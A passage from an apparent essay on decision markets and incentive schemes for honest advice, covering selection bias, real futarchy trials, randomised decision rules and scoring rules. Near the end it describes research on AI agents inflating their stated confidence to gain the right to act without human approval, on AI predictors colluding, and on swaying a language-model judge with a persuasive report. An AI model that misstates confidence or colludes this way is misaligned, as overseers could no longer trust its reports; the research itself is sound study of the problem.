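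The belief can survive only if something makes approval more likely in good times, such as private information that is scattered among traders, like the three traders' clues, and moves prices on the day of the decision. If the closing prices already contain that information, approval adds nothing to them. Otherwise, the bias can persist. The essay makes a good case that putting the market in charge does not guarantee unbiased prices, but not for its further claim that biased prices are the normal result.

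The essay acknowledges that its real-world evidence is thin. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like particular car features if the company tested them. Traders were too optimistic about features that traded at low and middling prices. The essay suggests they reasoned that Ford would only test a feature that seemed promising. That is possible, but ordinary optimism would produce the same pattern.

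### What have real trials found?

Manifold users also used a decision market to play rock-paper-scissors against a single opponent and won 4–3. Choosing moves at random would have won the match half the time.

In 2025 Optimism, a blockchain organisation, ran the most informative trial so far. A play-money market and the organisation's usual Grants Council each chose five projects from the same list of 22, and each chosen project was meant to receive a grant of 100,000 OP, Optimism's token. The aim was to increase, over 84 days, the value of the assets that users deposited on a group of linked blockchains. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 people took part, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

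The market and the council chose two of the same projects. Deposits in the market's choices grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's. Most of that difference came from Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection, so one different choice by the council could have erased most of the market's lead. The market picked the two projects that grew most, but it also picked the worst performer on either list.

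The forecasts were far too high. Traders expected the five winning projects to gain about $239 million in total, but a council member who commented on the results put the actual gain at about $31 million. Equally inflated forecasts don't affect which projects are chosen, because the choice depends only on their ranking. Optimism suspects that play money encouraged exaggeration because traders had no money at stake, and that some people were trying to win grants for their favourites. Decision selection bias may also have contributed, but its effect can't be separated from these other causes using the data.

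The council member also disputed the comparison, saying the council had seen little more than a list of names and that random selection would have been a better benchmark. Optimism replied that it had advised the council to run its usual application process.

None of this shows whether the grants caused the growth. A project that was already expanding would have been a good bet with or without a grant. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* includes a follow-up comparison of projects just above and below the market's cut-off. The fifth and sixth projects had almost identical forecasts, so it was close to chance which of them won a grant. The projects with grants appeared to grow more, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for the projects' earlier growth.

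The follow-up's 8,514 daily observations come from only 22 projects. Some projects in the comparison group also received grants. The council gave 100,000 OP each to Silo, which placed sixth, and to four other projects that the market had passed over. These council grants could hide a real effect of the market's grants.

*Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols* (Geer, 2025) describes a second trial, which used real money to forecast deposits at four lending services. The service with the highest forecast would receive $100,000 from the Uniswap Foundation. Morpho won. *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update* (Walsh, 2025) reports $70,000 of trading and average deposits at Morpho of more than $207 million over 30 days. But the same update lists a separate $250,000 commitment to Morpho for lending incentives, and nobody knows how the other three services would have done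 with the $100,000.

MetaDAO has used decision markets much more widely, running PASS and FAIL markets on token prices for projects on the Solana blockchain. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* counted at least a dozen teams using them, and Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* recorded six token launches in that quarter. These figures measure the system's popularity rather than the effects of its decisions. A co-founder of Sanctum, one of the participating projects, said in Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model* that a single success would be enough to win people over. One success might persuade people, but it wouldn't show that the decision caused it, because a token that rises after its market approves a proposal could have risen just as much if the market had rejected it.

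## How much random choice does honest scoring require, and what does it cost?

Random choice may solve both problems with decision markets. It can stop traders from profiting by lying about options that nobody will test, and it can break the link between the decision and news that arrives after trading. The decision maker could still take the best-looking option 99% of the time and choose at random otherwise. However, random choice will sometimes select a worse option, and making the chance of that very small has its own drawbacks.

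### Every option needs a chance

A decision rule turns the market's final predictions into a probability for each action. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty can be strictly best for traders only if the rule has full support, which means it gives every action a positive probability whatever the predictions are. Honesty is "strictly best" if each trader expects to earn the most by reporting their true beliefs, and changing the actions' probabilities would not change what they expect to earn.

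Choosing at random among the leading options isn't enough. Suppose a company compares solar, wind and tidal energy, drops the one with the lowest forecast and flips a coin between the other two. The final forecasts rule out tidal. Ann and Ben agree about solar and wind but disagree about tidal. For any report, each of them expects to earn

Σ *r*ₐ × (expected pay if the company takes action *a*),

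where *r*ₐ is the probability of action *a* and the sum covers all three actions. The term for tidal is zero, and Ann and Ben agree about the other two terms. Any given report therefore has the same expected pay for both of them, so the report that is best for Ann is also best for Ben. It can't be the honest report for both, because their beliefs differ.

The rule has a small exception if the company consults a single expert instead of a market. With a suitable payment formula, the company could, for example, rule out wind if the expert puts wind's chance at exactly 40%, but not at 40.1%. Chen and colleagues show that every such exception has forecasts arbitrarily close to it for which every action must have some chance of being chosen, and they doubt that the exceptions have any practical use.

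### Dividing the score by the probability

Giving every option some chance of being chosen, known as full support, doesn't by itself make honest forecasting the best strategy. In the earlier solar and wind example, the last trader could correct an inflated solar forecast but would earn nothing if the company then chose wind. Suppose the company instead takes the leading option with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. With ordinary scores, the trader still does better by falsely claiming that wind has no chance of success.

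Chen and colleagues' solution is a decision scoring rule that divides the score by the probability of the action taken. If *s* is any strictly proper score and *p*ₐ is the forecast for action *a*, the trader's expected pay is

Σ *r*ₐ × E[*s*(*p*ₐ, outcome) / *r*ₐ]

= Σ (*r*ₐ / *r*ₐ) × E[*s*(*p*ₐ, outcome)]

= Σ E[*s*(*p*ₐ, outcome)].

The first line multiplies the pay for each action by the chance of receiving it. The second moves the divisor outside the expectation, where it cancels. The last line no longer contains the probabilities, so a trader gains nothing by changing them. It equals the trader's total expected pay if each action had its own prediction market and every market settled. Honest reports maximise each term and therefore the sum.

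The same cancellation works when traders receive the improvement over the previous forecast. In the example, the expected pay becomes:

| Payment | Honest trader | Trader who claims wind has no chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 0.022 | 0.168 |
| Score divided by the action's probability | 0.222 | −0.098 |

The lie now loses money because the company still picks wind one time in ten, and when it does, the penalty for the false wind forecast is ten times as large.

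Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If the assistant is more likely to grade some questions, students will neglect the others. Suppose the assistant grades the first question with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, and divides the mark by the probability of grading that question. A student who deserves 8 points on the first and 6 on the second gets either 10 or 30, for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14, the same total the student would get if the assistant graded both.

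More complicated formulas also work, but all of them divide by the probability somewhere. Chen and colleagues prove that every strictly proper payment has the form

*G*(*P*) − *G*′(*P*) : *P* + *G*′ₐ,ω(*P*) / *r*ₐ,

where *P* is the trader's table of predictions, *G* is a strictly convex function of that table, *G*′ is its slope, and the colon means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. The last term is the only one that depends on the action *a* and the outcome ω.

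Traders don't need to know each action's probability in advance, as long as they trust that none will be zero. The decision maker can set these probabilities after seeing the closing prices.

The guarantee covers a trader who considers only the pay for the current prediction. Someone who trades repeatedly might still mislead others and profit by correcting them later, as in ordinary prediction markets. The formula also doesn't stop a solar company from lying to win a contract.

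### What the random draws cost

Suppose the worse of two actions would cost a company $10 million more than the better one. If the company takes the worse action with a probability of 1%, the expected loss is $100,000 per decision, even if the forecasts were right. With ten such actions, each taken with a probability of 1%, the expected loss would be $1 million.

The company also has to multiply the scores for the inferior action by 100, because it pays them only once in 100 decisions on average. A correction that would earn $1,000 in an ordinary prediction market has a 1% chance of earning $100,000 and otherwise earns nothing. The average is the same, but the standard deviation is about $9,950. A trader who makes such a correction in each of 100 decisions has a 37% chance of earning nothing from them.

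If a score *s* is given with probability *r* and divided by *r* when given, its variance is *s*²(1/*r* − 1). Halving a small *r* halves the expected loss from inferior choices but roughly doubles this variance. The proofs assume that traders care only about their average pay. Traders who dislike risk may demand more money or decline to take part.

The organiser of an ordinary prediction market can cap the total loss in advance, however many people trade. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, show that a decision market has no such cap if its rule lets the probability of choosing an action get arbitrarily close to zero. To stay within a budget, they suggest setting each action's minimum probability to the most the organiser could owe on it before weighting, divided by the budget.

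If the organiser could owe $10,000 on either of two actions and has $1 million, each action must have at least a 1% chance of being chosen, so the favourite can have up to 99%. With only $100,000, each needs at least 10%. In the $10 million example, the smaller budget would raise the expected loss due to inferior choices from $100,000 to $1 million per decision. The organiser could instead offer smaller rewards, but would attract less information.

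Even a company that can afford these costs may not keep its promise to follow the draw. It already has the forecasts when it makes the draw, so if the draw selects an action that will waste $10 million, the company would do better to draw again. Traders who expect this will assume the action has no chance of being chosen and lose their incentive to forecast its outcome honestly. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who would have to risk hiring the slower of two developers, which they call "simply not credible behavior". A contract or an independent body could enforce the draw, but the company would have to give up control of the decision.

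In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also expects random decisions to work but to be expensive. A LessWrong commenter, vin, quotes a cheaper proposal of Hanson's, in which the organisation randomly rejects about 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise have accepted. The organisation sometimes misses a good change but never adopts a bad one just to test it. For a change worth $10 million, the expected cost is $500,000.

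Hanson thinks that this would give good estimates of what happens without a change, but that selection bias might still distort the estimates for adopting one. The difference between the two prices could still be right if bets on rejection count only when the random draw caused the rejection. Both prices would then refer to cases in which the change would have gone ahead without the draw, so their difference would measure the change's effect in those cases. The advantage of this approach depends on rejection being the safe option, but refusing a bank bailout during a crisis could be as drastic as any new policy.

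### Moving the risk to someone else

Weighted scores can leave traders with large debts. A trader who makes a forecast worse owes the organiser money, and dividing the score by a probability of 1% makes the debt 100 times as large. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) proposes selling shares instead, so that traders pay everything in advance.

A wind share pays only if the company chooses wind and wind makes a profit, but it pays 1/*r* dollars instead of $1, where *r* is the probability that the company chooses wind. If that probability is 1%, the share pays $100. A trader who gives wind a 40% chance of a profit values the share at 0.01 × 0.4 × $100, or 40 cents, the same as an ordinary $1 share. Unlike in Hanson's original design, buyers get no refund if the company chooses something else.

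The expected pay is the same as with weighted scores, but the risks are different. In one of Wang and Pfeiffer's examples, a trader raises the forecast for one action from 50% to 88% and lowers the forecast for another from 50% to 27%. If the second action has a 1% chance of being chosen, their formulas give these maximum losses:

| Payment | Trader | Organiser |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted scores | $62.01 | $37.99 |
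| Shares | $2.05 | $97.95 |

The trader can lose only the $2.05 that the shares cost. The organiser can't know its own maximum loss in advance, because traders may buy any number of shares in one action and few or none in the others. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest using outside insurers, who would collect a premium and pay the organiser if an unlikely action was selected. This helps only if the insurers have enough money, and the company must still sometimes take an inferior action.

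*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) removes the need for random choice by having experts predict something that the decision maker will see whichever option it chooses. Suppose a company is choosing between two product lines and has confidential results from a customer trial of one of them. The experts forecast whether the trial was favourable, and the company pays them for accuracy. It then combines their forecasts with the trial results and always takes the option that looks best.

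The company can learn what the experts know about the product from their forecasts of the trial result, because their evidence and the trial are both related to the product's success. Suppose success and failure are equally likely, and an expert's evidence and the trial are each correct two-thirds of the time. An expert with favourable evidence gives the product a 2/3 chance of success. The chance that the trial was also favourable is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. If the expert reports 5/9, the company can infer the 2/3.

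A company without its own evidence could get some from an adviser who receives a share of its profits, and use it to score the other advisers. Or it could ask two experts for their evidence and pay them for agreeing, minus a penalty for blind agreement that is calculated from earlier tasks.

Wang and Pfeiffer simulated the version in which the company has its own evidence, using three software agents that learned by trial and error. After about 5 million rounds, the company's choices were as good as those of a statistical model that could see all the evidence. They have not tested this version with people.

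All three versions assume that the experts' evidence is independent of the evidence used to score them, except that both are related to the true outcome. They also assume that the people whose evidence serves as the benchmark don't collude with the forecasters, and in the first version the company must report its own evidence honestly. The benchmark may also miss what an expert knows. For example, an expert who has learned that a new regulation will ruin the product gains nothing by revealing this if the regulation couldn't have affected the customer trial.

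### Is a small random share enough to remove selection bias?

The critic who devised the bronze bull example argues that a little randomness wouldn't prevent selection bias in decision markets. In that example, the market approves the bull 70% of the time in good times and 30% of the time in bad ones. The approval price is 0.15 above the rejection price, even though the bull does 0.05 of harm.

If the organiser decides a share ε of cases by coin flip, an approval rate of *a* becomes

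(1 − ε)*a* + ε/2.

With ε = 5%, the two approval rates become 69% and 31%, and the bull's advantage falls only from 0.15 to 0.14. The bull would lose only if the organiser decided more than 75% of cases by coin flip.

That calculation is correct if every bet that settles counts equally, but dividing by the probability of the action taken changes the result. With a 5% chance of a coin flip, a proposal that the market favours passes with probability 0.975, and one that it opposes passes with probability 0.025. Bets on approval therefore count about 1.03 times in the first case and 40 times in the second. On average, their weight in good times is

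0.7 × 0.975 × (1/0.975) + 0.3 × 0.025 × (1/0.025) = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.

In bad times it is 0.3 + 0.7, which is also 1. Approval no longer suggests that times are good, so the approval contract is worth 0.70 and the rejection contract 0.75. The bull loses, with the same 5% of random decisions that barely helped before. (Researchers use the same weighting to evaluate policies from past records.)

The weights work only if they match the probabilities the decision maker actually used after seeing all the information that influenced the choice. In the Polish example, the board would have to leave some chance of entering Poland even if its confidential study found weak demand, and use that chance to weight the bets. If it announced a 2.5% chance but secretly ruled out Poland after a bad study, the price would go back to $6 million, although the true average is $4 million.

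### Can bets count only after a random choice?

*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a LessWrong post, describes a way to get unbiased prices with very few random decisions. The organiser cancels all the bets with 99.9% probability, and the decision maker then uses the prices however they like. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, the decision maker picks an action at random and the bets on it count. Dynomight had proposed a similar scheme with a 20-sided die, in which the bets count only if it lands on 20.

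The bronze bull objection, that traders will price in any regular influence the market has on decisions, doesn't apply to this scheme because bets count only when the prices had no influence. However, traders have little reason to do research for a market that settles once in 1,000 times.

The post's remedy is to make the rewards 1,000 times as large. An organiser who would normally spend $10,000 to attract traders could offer $10 million instead, and an insurer might charge about $10,010 to cover the 0.1% chance of having to pay it. One commenter suggests running 1,000 markets on different questions and settling only one at random, so that the same money can back bets in all of them. Others worry that traders would have to lock up money that could earn interest elsewhere, and that manipulation would be cheap when most bets have no consequences.

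A worked example shows how cheap it could be to manipulate the market. Two firms, Pork, Inc. and Honest Little Guy, want the same government contract. Honest Little Guy would do a better job, but Pork has more money. In 1% of cases, a coin flip picks the firm, and bets count only then. In the other 99%, officials choose the firm with the higher market price 80% of the time.

Pork buys its own contracts to keep their price higher. It wins the government contract this way with probability 0.99 × 0.8 = 79.2%, but its bets count only 0.5% of the time. If the contract is worth *B* to Pork and it would lose *L* on its bets, its expected gain is

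0.792*B* − 0.005*L*.

Pork breaks even at *L* = 158.4*B*, so for a contract worth $1 million, it could risk about $158 million. This estimate is somewhat too high because it doesn't account for the chance that Pork would have won without manipulation. If officials choose the firm with the lower price in the other 20% of cases, manipulation raises Pork's chances by about 59 percentage points, which reduces the amount it could risk to about $119 million.

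An honest trader could bet against Pork, but the returns are poor. Suppose a $1 million bet on Honest Little Guy would make a 20% profit if it counted. It has only a 0.5% chance of counting, so the expected profit is $1,000. Lending the money safely for a month at 5% a year would earn over $4,000.

One reader of the essay suggested letting traders use "lottery collateral" instead of cash. A provider would sell claims that pay $1 only if the bets count. Since the probability of that is 0.5%, each claim should cost about half a cent. The honest trader could spend $5,000 on enough claims to back the $1 million bet. The expected profit would still be $1,000, but the trader would tie up only $5,000, which would otherwise earn about $21 in interest over the month.

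In another version, traders would bet without putting up any money and receive a bill only if the bets counted. The essay's objection was that some might not pay. With lottery collateral, the provider's money backs the bets. The provider doesn't have to worry that buyers know more than it does, because the payout depends only on a random draw. It could also sell claims on many markets, designed so that few would pay out together, and so wouldn't have to hold $1 for every $1 it promised.

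This would remove most of the cost of locking up money, but not the risk. Pork's backers could buy the claims too. To match a $158 million position, their opponents would have to spend about $792,000 on claims, and they would lose all of it 199 times out of 200.

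## Can advisers be paid to be honest when the best option is always taken?

A firm that refuses to choose at random can't make an adviser forecast every option honestly, but it can get an honest recommendation by asking only which option is best and paying the adviser a share of the profit. An adviser who is paid 5% of the profit earns most by naming the market with the highest expected profit. Their pay doesn't depend on accuracy, so they gain nothing by steering the firm towards a market that is easier to forecast.

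The payment has to rise in proportion to the profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, point out that an exponential reward would make advisers favour risky options. Suppose Spain would certainly bring a profit of $2 million, while Poland is equally likely to bring nothing or $3 million. Spain is better on average, but an adviser who receives *e*^*y* for a profit of *y* million would expect a reward of about 10.5 from Poland and 7.4 from Spain.

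The size of the adviser's share of the gain matters if the adviser has to pay for research. Suppose research would add $1 million to the firm's expected profit, but the firm doesn't know what it costs. An adviser who gets 10% of the gain won't spend more than $100,000, so the firm could miss out on nearly $900,000. An adviser who gets 90% would do the research, but the firm could end up paying $900,000 for something that cost almost nothing. A half share limits the firm's loss to $500,000 in both cases, and Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other payment scheme has a better worst case. With two advisers, each should get a third. A firm that knows the research is cheap can offer much less.

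### Selling shares at a rising price

Paying an adviser a fixed share of the profit gives them a reason to recommend the best option, but not to forecast its profit accurately. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows how to get that forecast too. The firm sells the adviser shares in whichever option it takes, at a price that rises with each share. The adviser buys until the next share costs more than they think it is worth, so the number of shares they buy reveals the profit they expect.

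Suppose each share pays $1,000 for every $1 million of profit. The price starts at zero and rises steadily by $100 per share, so *n* shares cost $50*n*² in total. The adviser expects $6 million from Spain and $4 million from Poland. A share in the Spanish venture is worth $6,000 to them, so they stop buying at 60 shares. They could instead state a forecast and let the firm work out how many shares to sell them.

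| Advice | Shares | Cost | Expected payout | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, $6 million (honest) | 60 | $180,000 | $360,000 | $180,000 |
| Spain, $8 million | 80 | $320,000 | $480,000 | $160,000 |
| Spain, $4 million | 40 | $80,000 | $240,000 | $160,000 |
| Poland, $4 million | 40 | $80,000 | $160,000 | $80,000 |
| Poland, $6 million | 60 | $180,000 | $240,000 | $60,000 |

If the adviser expects μ million and states *m*, their expected gain is

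$5,000 × [μ² − (*m* − μ)²].

Othman and Sandholm's accuracy payment with a bonus for success has the same form, so it was already a sale of shares in success.

Other price schedules also work if they are the same for every option and the price never falls as the adviser buys more shares. If Polish shares were cheaper, the adviser might recommend Poland just to get the discount. A firm that only needs to know whether the expected profit exceeds $5 million could offer a single block of shares at that price. It should also give the adviser a few free shares, because an adviser who expected less than $5 million in every market would otherwise buy nothing and have no reason to care which market the firm chose.

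### Why the firm can't pay for more detail

The firm might also want to know how risky Spain is, but paying the expert for that forecast would give them a reason to recommend a worse plan. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who receives the quadratic score for predicting the outcome of the recommended action. If Spain is equally likely to bring $3, $5, $7 or $9 million, an honest forecast has an expected score of 1/4. An honest forecast for a plan that is certain to earn nothing scores 1, so the expert recommends that plan instead.

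Adding a share of the profit to the accuracy payment doesn't solve the problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a payment rule never rewards dishonesty, the only thing it can strictly reward an adviser for revealing about the outcome is its expected value to the decision maker. A simple version of the argument compares a safe plan that brings $5 million with a gamble that is equally likely to bring $2 million or $8 million:

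1. Honest advice must earn the same for both plans. If it earned more for the safe plan, the adviser would recommend that plan even when the gamble was slightly better. Call this amount *h*.
2. A third plan is equally likely to turn out like the safe plan or like the gamble. It has the same average profit, so describing it honestly also earns *h*.
3. That *h* is the average of what the description would earn if it were given for the safe plan and for the gamble. Neither amount can exceed *h*, or the adviser would gain by giving the description falsely. Both must therefore equal *h*.
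4. An adviser who recommends the safe plan therefore loses nothing by describing it as the third plan.

The firm can still pay for forecasts of things the advice can't affect, such as the customer trial in Wang and Pfeiffer's scheme. It can also split the job between two people. One recommends a market and is paid a share of the profit. The other forecasts the full range of outcomes for that market and is paid according to an ordinary accuracy score. This works if the forecaster can't change the recommendation.

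### Why advisers must not profit from failure

Suppose a second adviser thinks that Spain will bring $5 million, not $6 million. In an ordinary market, they could profit by short-selling, which means selling shares they don't own and paying the buyer whatever the shares turn out to be worth. If they sold 20 shares at $6,000 each, they would expect to make $20,000. But if they could then talk the firm into entering a market that would bring only $1 million, they would expect to make $100,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when any adviser might change the decision, no adviser can be allowed to profit from the project's failure.

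This makes it hard to reward advisers for changing the firm's decision. An adviser whose discovery saves the firm from a disastrous choice must earn the same as one who confirms its plans, if both end up expecting the same profit and have the same beliefs about what the other advisers know. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest offering more shares to advisers who are likely to have useful information, before anyone knows what that information is.

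### What shares require

The scheme assumes that advisers care only about their average pay. Suppose Spain is equally likely to bring the firm nothing or $12 million, while Poland will certainly bring $5 million. An adviser who honestly recommends Spain buys 60 shares and either loses $180,000 or gains $540,000. Recommending Poland guarantees the adviser $125,000. Many advisers would recommend Poland, although Spain is worth $1 million more to the firm on average.

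Advisers may also have an interest in the decision. In the table above, the adviser expects to gain $100,000 more by honestly recommending Spain than by recommending Poland, so a Polish landlord could buy the recommendation with a commission above $100,000. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) shows how to adjust the pay if the firm knows about such an interest. If the firm is unsure of the interest's size, Boutilier bounds how far the adviser will misreport and how much the firm can lose. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) designs contracts for advisers who keep their interest secret. The firm has to pay extra to get honest advice, and this cost distorts its decision.

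The firm also has to measure the result in a way the adviser cannot tamper with. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) considers AI agents that bid to move a company's computer system to new software. If a language model reads the winner's report and decides whether the job succeeded, a persuasive report can raise the winner's pay. Hidden tests and later audits are harder to influence.

Della Penna calculates how much a flawed assessment can weaken the incentive to be honest. Let *L* be the difference between the highest and lowest possible payments, and let ε be the most by which the assessment's probabilities can differ from those of a sound one. The advantage of honesty falls by at most 2*L*ε. Half of this limit accounts for an adviser manipulating the assessment, and half for an adviser telling a biased assessor what it already tends to accept. If payments range over $10,000 and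 ε is 3%, the advantage falls by at most $600.

Larger payments don't fix a bad assessment. If honesty would earn $500 more than lying under a sound assessment, a $600 loss from a bad one could exceed that advantage, and multiplying all payments by ten would multiply both the advantage and the loss by ten. If ε were 2%, the loss would be at most $400, leaving an advantage of at least $100. Multiplying payments by ten would raise that advantage to at least $1,000, enough to outweigh a smaller outside commission.

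### Making two predictors compete

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, objects that shares require a decision maker to specify how much each outcome is worth, which is hard outside business. A decision maker could instead rate the result afterwards, but some outcomes might change their values or stop them from reporting honestly. Hudson's solution is to have at least two predictors forecast the outcomes of every action. The decision maker takes the action whose forecast they like best, and each predictor receives

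their own score − the average score of the other predictors.

Any strictly proper score that treats all outcomes alike works, such as the Brier or logarithmic score. The payments always add up to zero, so no adviser gains when an action with a predictable outcome raises everyone's score.

In the earlier example, two actions had success chances of 0.5 and 0.25, and a single expert gained by understating the first chance as 0.2. If there is also an honest rival, and the decision maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action, the first action is still chosen, and the liar expects to lose about 0.097 to the rival under the logarithmic score. The liar could get the second action chosen by claiming it has a 0.6 chance, but would expect to lose about 0.110.

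Hudson proves that the decision maker always gets the best action and a true forecast for it when the predictors are in equilibrium, meaning that none can gain by changing their own forecasts. Any predictor can guarantee an expected payment of at least zero by telling the truth. Since the payments add up to zero, each predictor must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. Two kinds of lie are therefore ruled out, because they would let a rival expect more than zero. If someone overstates an inferior action and gets it chosen, a rival can profit by telling the truth about it without changing the decision. If someone understates the best action, a rival can profit by stating its true chance and getting it chosen.

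Forecasts for the rejected actions may still be wrong, but no predictor gains by lying about them. If the decision maker chooses at random among several acceptable actions, the predictors have a reason to be honest about all of them, and the decision maker never has to risk a disastrous action.

When two predictors disagree, believing the more favourable forecast means ignoring half the evidence. Averaging the forecasts also works with two predictors, but it can fail with three. Suppose the best action has a 0.6 chance of success and the next best has 0.55, but all three predictors say the best has no chance and forecast the other correctly. By changing its forecasts, one predictor could raise the best action's average to at most 0.33 and lower the other's only to 0.37. The second-best action would still be chosen, so no predictor gains by telling the truth alone.

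### What if the predictors know different things?

Hudson's proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities, so they don't cover the usual reason for consulting several people. Suppose Ann knows that solar has a 1/3 chance of making a profit, but Ben believes the chance is 2/3. They agree that wind's chance is 2/5. If both report honestly and the company believes the more favourable forecast for each option, it invests in solar, which is the worse option. Ann expects to win 2/9 from Ben under the quadratic score, so she has a reason not to correct his mistake before they report.

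Averaging the forecasts restores the incentive to lie. If wind's chance is 0.55 and Ann and Ben both know it, honest forecasts give wind an average of 0.55 and solar an average of 0.5. The company picks wind, and Ann earns nothing because she and Ben agree. If she says wind's chance is 0.4, its average falls to 0.475, the company picks solar, and she again expects to win 2/9.

Collusion is another weakness. Two predictors can't both make money by lying together, but if both falsely say that Poland is better and give identical forecasts, each receives zero, the same as if both were honest. Even a small commission could then make the lie worthwhile. Each could profit by betraying the other, which might keep two strangers honest. This incentive may offer less protection if the predictors are copies of one AI model that make the same choice for the same reasons. Della Penna also lists collusion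 among the unsolved problems of paying for advice.

Hudson tested the idea by training small neural networks as predictors in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities of the outcomes. The training method allowed the predictors to improve their scores by influencing the decision. Some predictors trained alone, while others competed with an identical copy or with a second forecast from the same network, made with different parts of it switched off at random.

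Predictors that trained alone steered the decision maker towards predictable actions, so they became the most accurate about the actions it took. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. When predictors competed, both kept improving. Competition between two different forecasts also removed manipulation that networks had already learned, and it worked faster than training that ignored the forecasts' influence on the decision.

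The experiment did not test a decision maker who always takes the best option. The simulated decision maker chose at random, with better-looking actions more likely, so every action had some chance of being chosen. Switching off parts of a network also produces different errors, but it doesn't give one predictor facts that the other lacks.

### When advisers can't see each other's reports

When several advisers report at the same time, none can be sure which option will win, and this uncertainty can replace random choice by the decision maker. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (York, Dahleh and Parkes, 2021) applies this idea to small loans in poor countries, where lenders know little about borrowers but the borrowers' neighbours know a lot. Several advisers privately state each borrower's chance of repaying. The lender combines their figures and lends to the borrowers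 rated most likely to repay, with no random draw.

If the lender has enough money for everyone who qualifies, an accuracy score with a suitable cut-off works. Suppose a borrower qualifies when the recommenders' average estimate of the chance of repayment is above 50%, and two of the three recommenders have said 70% and 60%. The loan then goes ahead if the third says more than 20%, so York and colleagues set the third recommender's pay so that this person expects to gain from the loan only if they believe the chance is above 20%. Someone who believes it is 40% wants the loan to go ahead, someone who believes it is 10% wants to block it, and both can get what they want by telling the truth. For honesty to be strictly best, there must be some chance that the other reports are high enough to secure the loan whatever this recommender says.

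This fails when the lender can make only one loan. In one example, honest reports average a 57% chance of repayment for the first borrower and 55% for the second. One recommender expects to earn 0.07 if the first borrower gets the loan. They can raise their expected earnings to 0.17 by claiming that the first borrower will never repay, which moves the loan to the second.

York and colleagues' solution pays each recommender a share of the result and charges them for changing the decision. Suppose each recommender receives $100 if the chosen borrower repays. The recommender in the example believes that the first borrower has a 40% chance of repaying and the second 85%. If the recommender is honest, the loan goes to the first borrower and the recommender expects $40. Lying to move the loan to the second borrower would raise this to $85, but it would also reduce the other two recommenders' combined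 expected pay from $130 to $80, according to their reports. The recommender would have to pay the $50 difference, which leaves only $35.

Each recommender's influence must be limited. If the lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, each recommender's weight must be below 20%, so the lender needs at least six recommenders. The incentive may also be weak in practice. If everyone knows who will get the loan, a careful report about anyone else has almost no chance of affecting the decision or the pay. York and colleagues had begun a trial with 100 agricultural borrowers in Uganda but report no results.

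### AI agents that need approval to act

A stake in the decision can spoil honesty even if every prediction gets a score. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study AI agents that state how confident they are and may act without human approval only if the figure is high enough. An agent's reward has one part for accurate confidence and another for acting alone. Using the Brier score, they show that an agent gains by exaggerating just enough to get approval whenever

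*w*_A *R* > *w*_C (*r*_min − *p*)²,

where *p* is its true chance of success, *r*_min is the confidence it needs, *R* is the task's reward, and *w*_A and *w*_C are the weights on acting alone and on accuracy. If an agent has a 60% chance and needs 80%, exaggerating costs it only 0.2² = 0.04 when *w*_C is 1. Any larger reward for acting makes the lie worthwhile.

An overseer who expects exaggeration can raise the approval threshold. Suppose the reward for acting is 0.04 and the overseer wants agents to act only if their chance of success is at least 70%. With a threshold of 90%, an agent with a 70% chance breaks even by exaggerating, and agents with a lower chance do better by telling the truth. The overseer approves the right tasks, but every agent between 70% and 90% claims to be 90% confident. If the reward is more than 0.09, the overseer will approve some agents below 70% even with a threshold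 of 100%.

The trilemma is that if some of an agent's tasks fall below the threshold, it can't always choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and act alone. It has to ask for help, exaggerate its confidence or do something safer and less useful.

Lovén and colleagues tested this with 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks. A language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, produced up to 32 answers to each task, and a program selected the answer with the highest total reward for accurate confidence and for confidence that passed a threshold. They varied the number of answers, the threshold, the reward for passing it and the random seed across 540 configurations. With 32 answers, the average Brier penalty was 41.2% higher when passing the threshold had four times the weight of accuracy than when it had none. On tasks where the model's success rate was below a 70% threshold, the share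 of selected answers with confidence just above the threshold rose by 47.2 percentage points. With no reward for passing, selection halved the Brier penalty. They found the same pattern in two other models.

These results show what happens when a program selects answers for high confidence. The model did not learn to exaggerate, and the program had access to the correct answers. The experiment did not test whether training with such rewards teaches an agent to misstate its confidence.

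Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies. An enforced rule can make the agent report truthfully and hand uncertain tasks to someone competent. Alternatively, a separate AI critic that gets no reward for approvals can state the confidence. The critic has to know as much about the agent's chances of success as the agent does.

A reward that depends on success, as a share does, would also help. If an agent gained 0.2 when it acted and succeeded but lost 0.8 when it acted and failed, then with a 60% chance of success it would lose 0.2 on average by getting approval. It would no longer gain by exaggerating. But if the agent also valued acting alone for its own sake, its developers would need to know how much it valued this, just as the firm needs to know about an adviser's secret commission.

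## How can records of past decisions show how other advice would have done?

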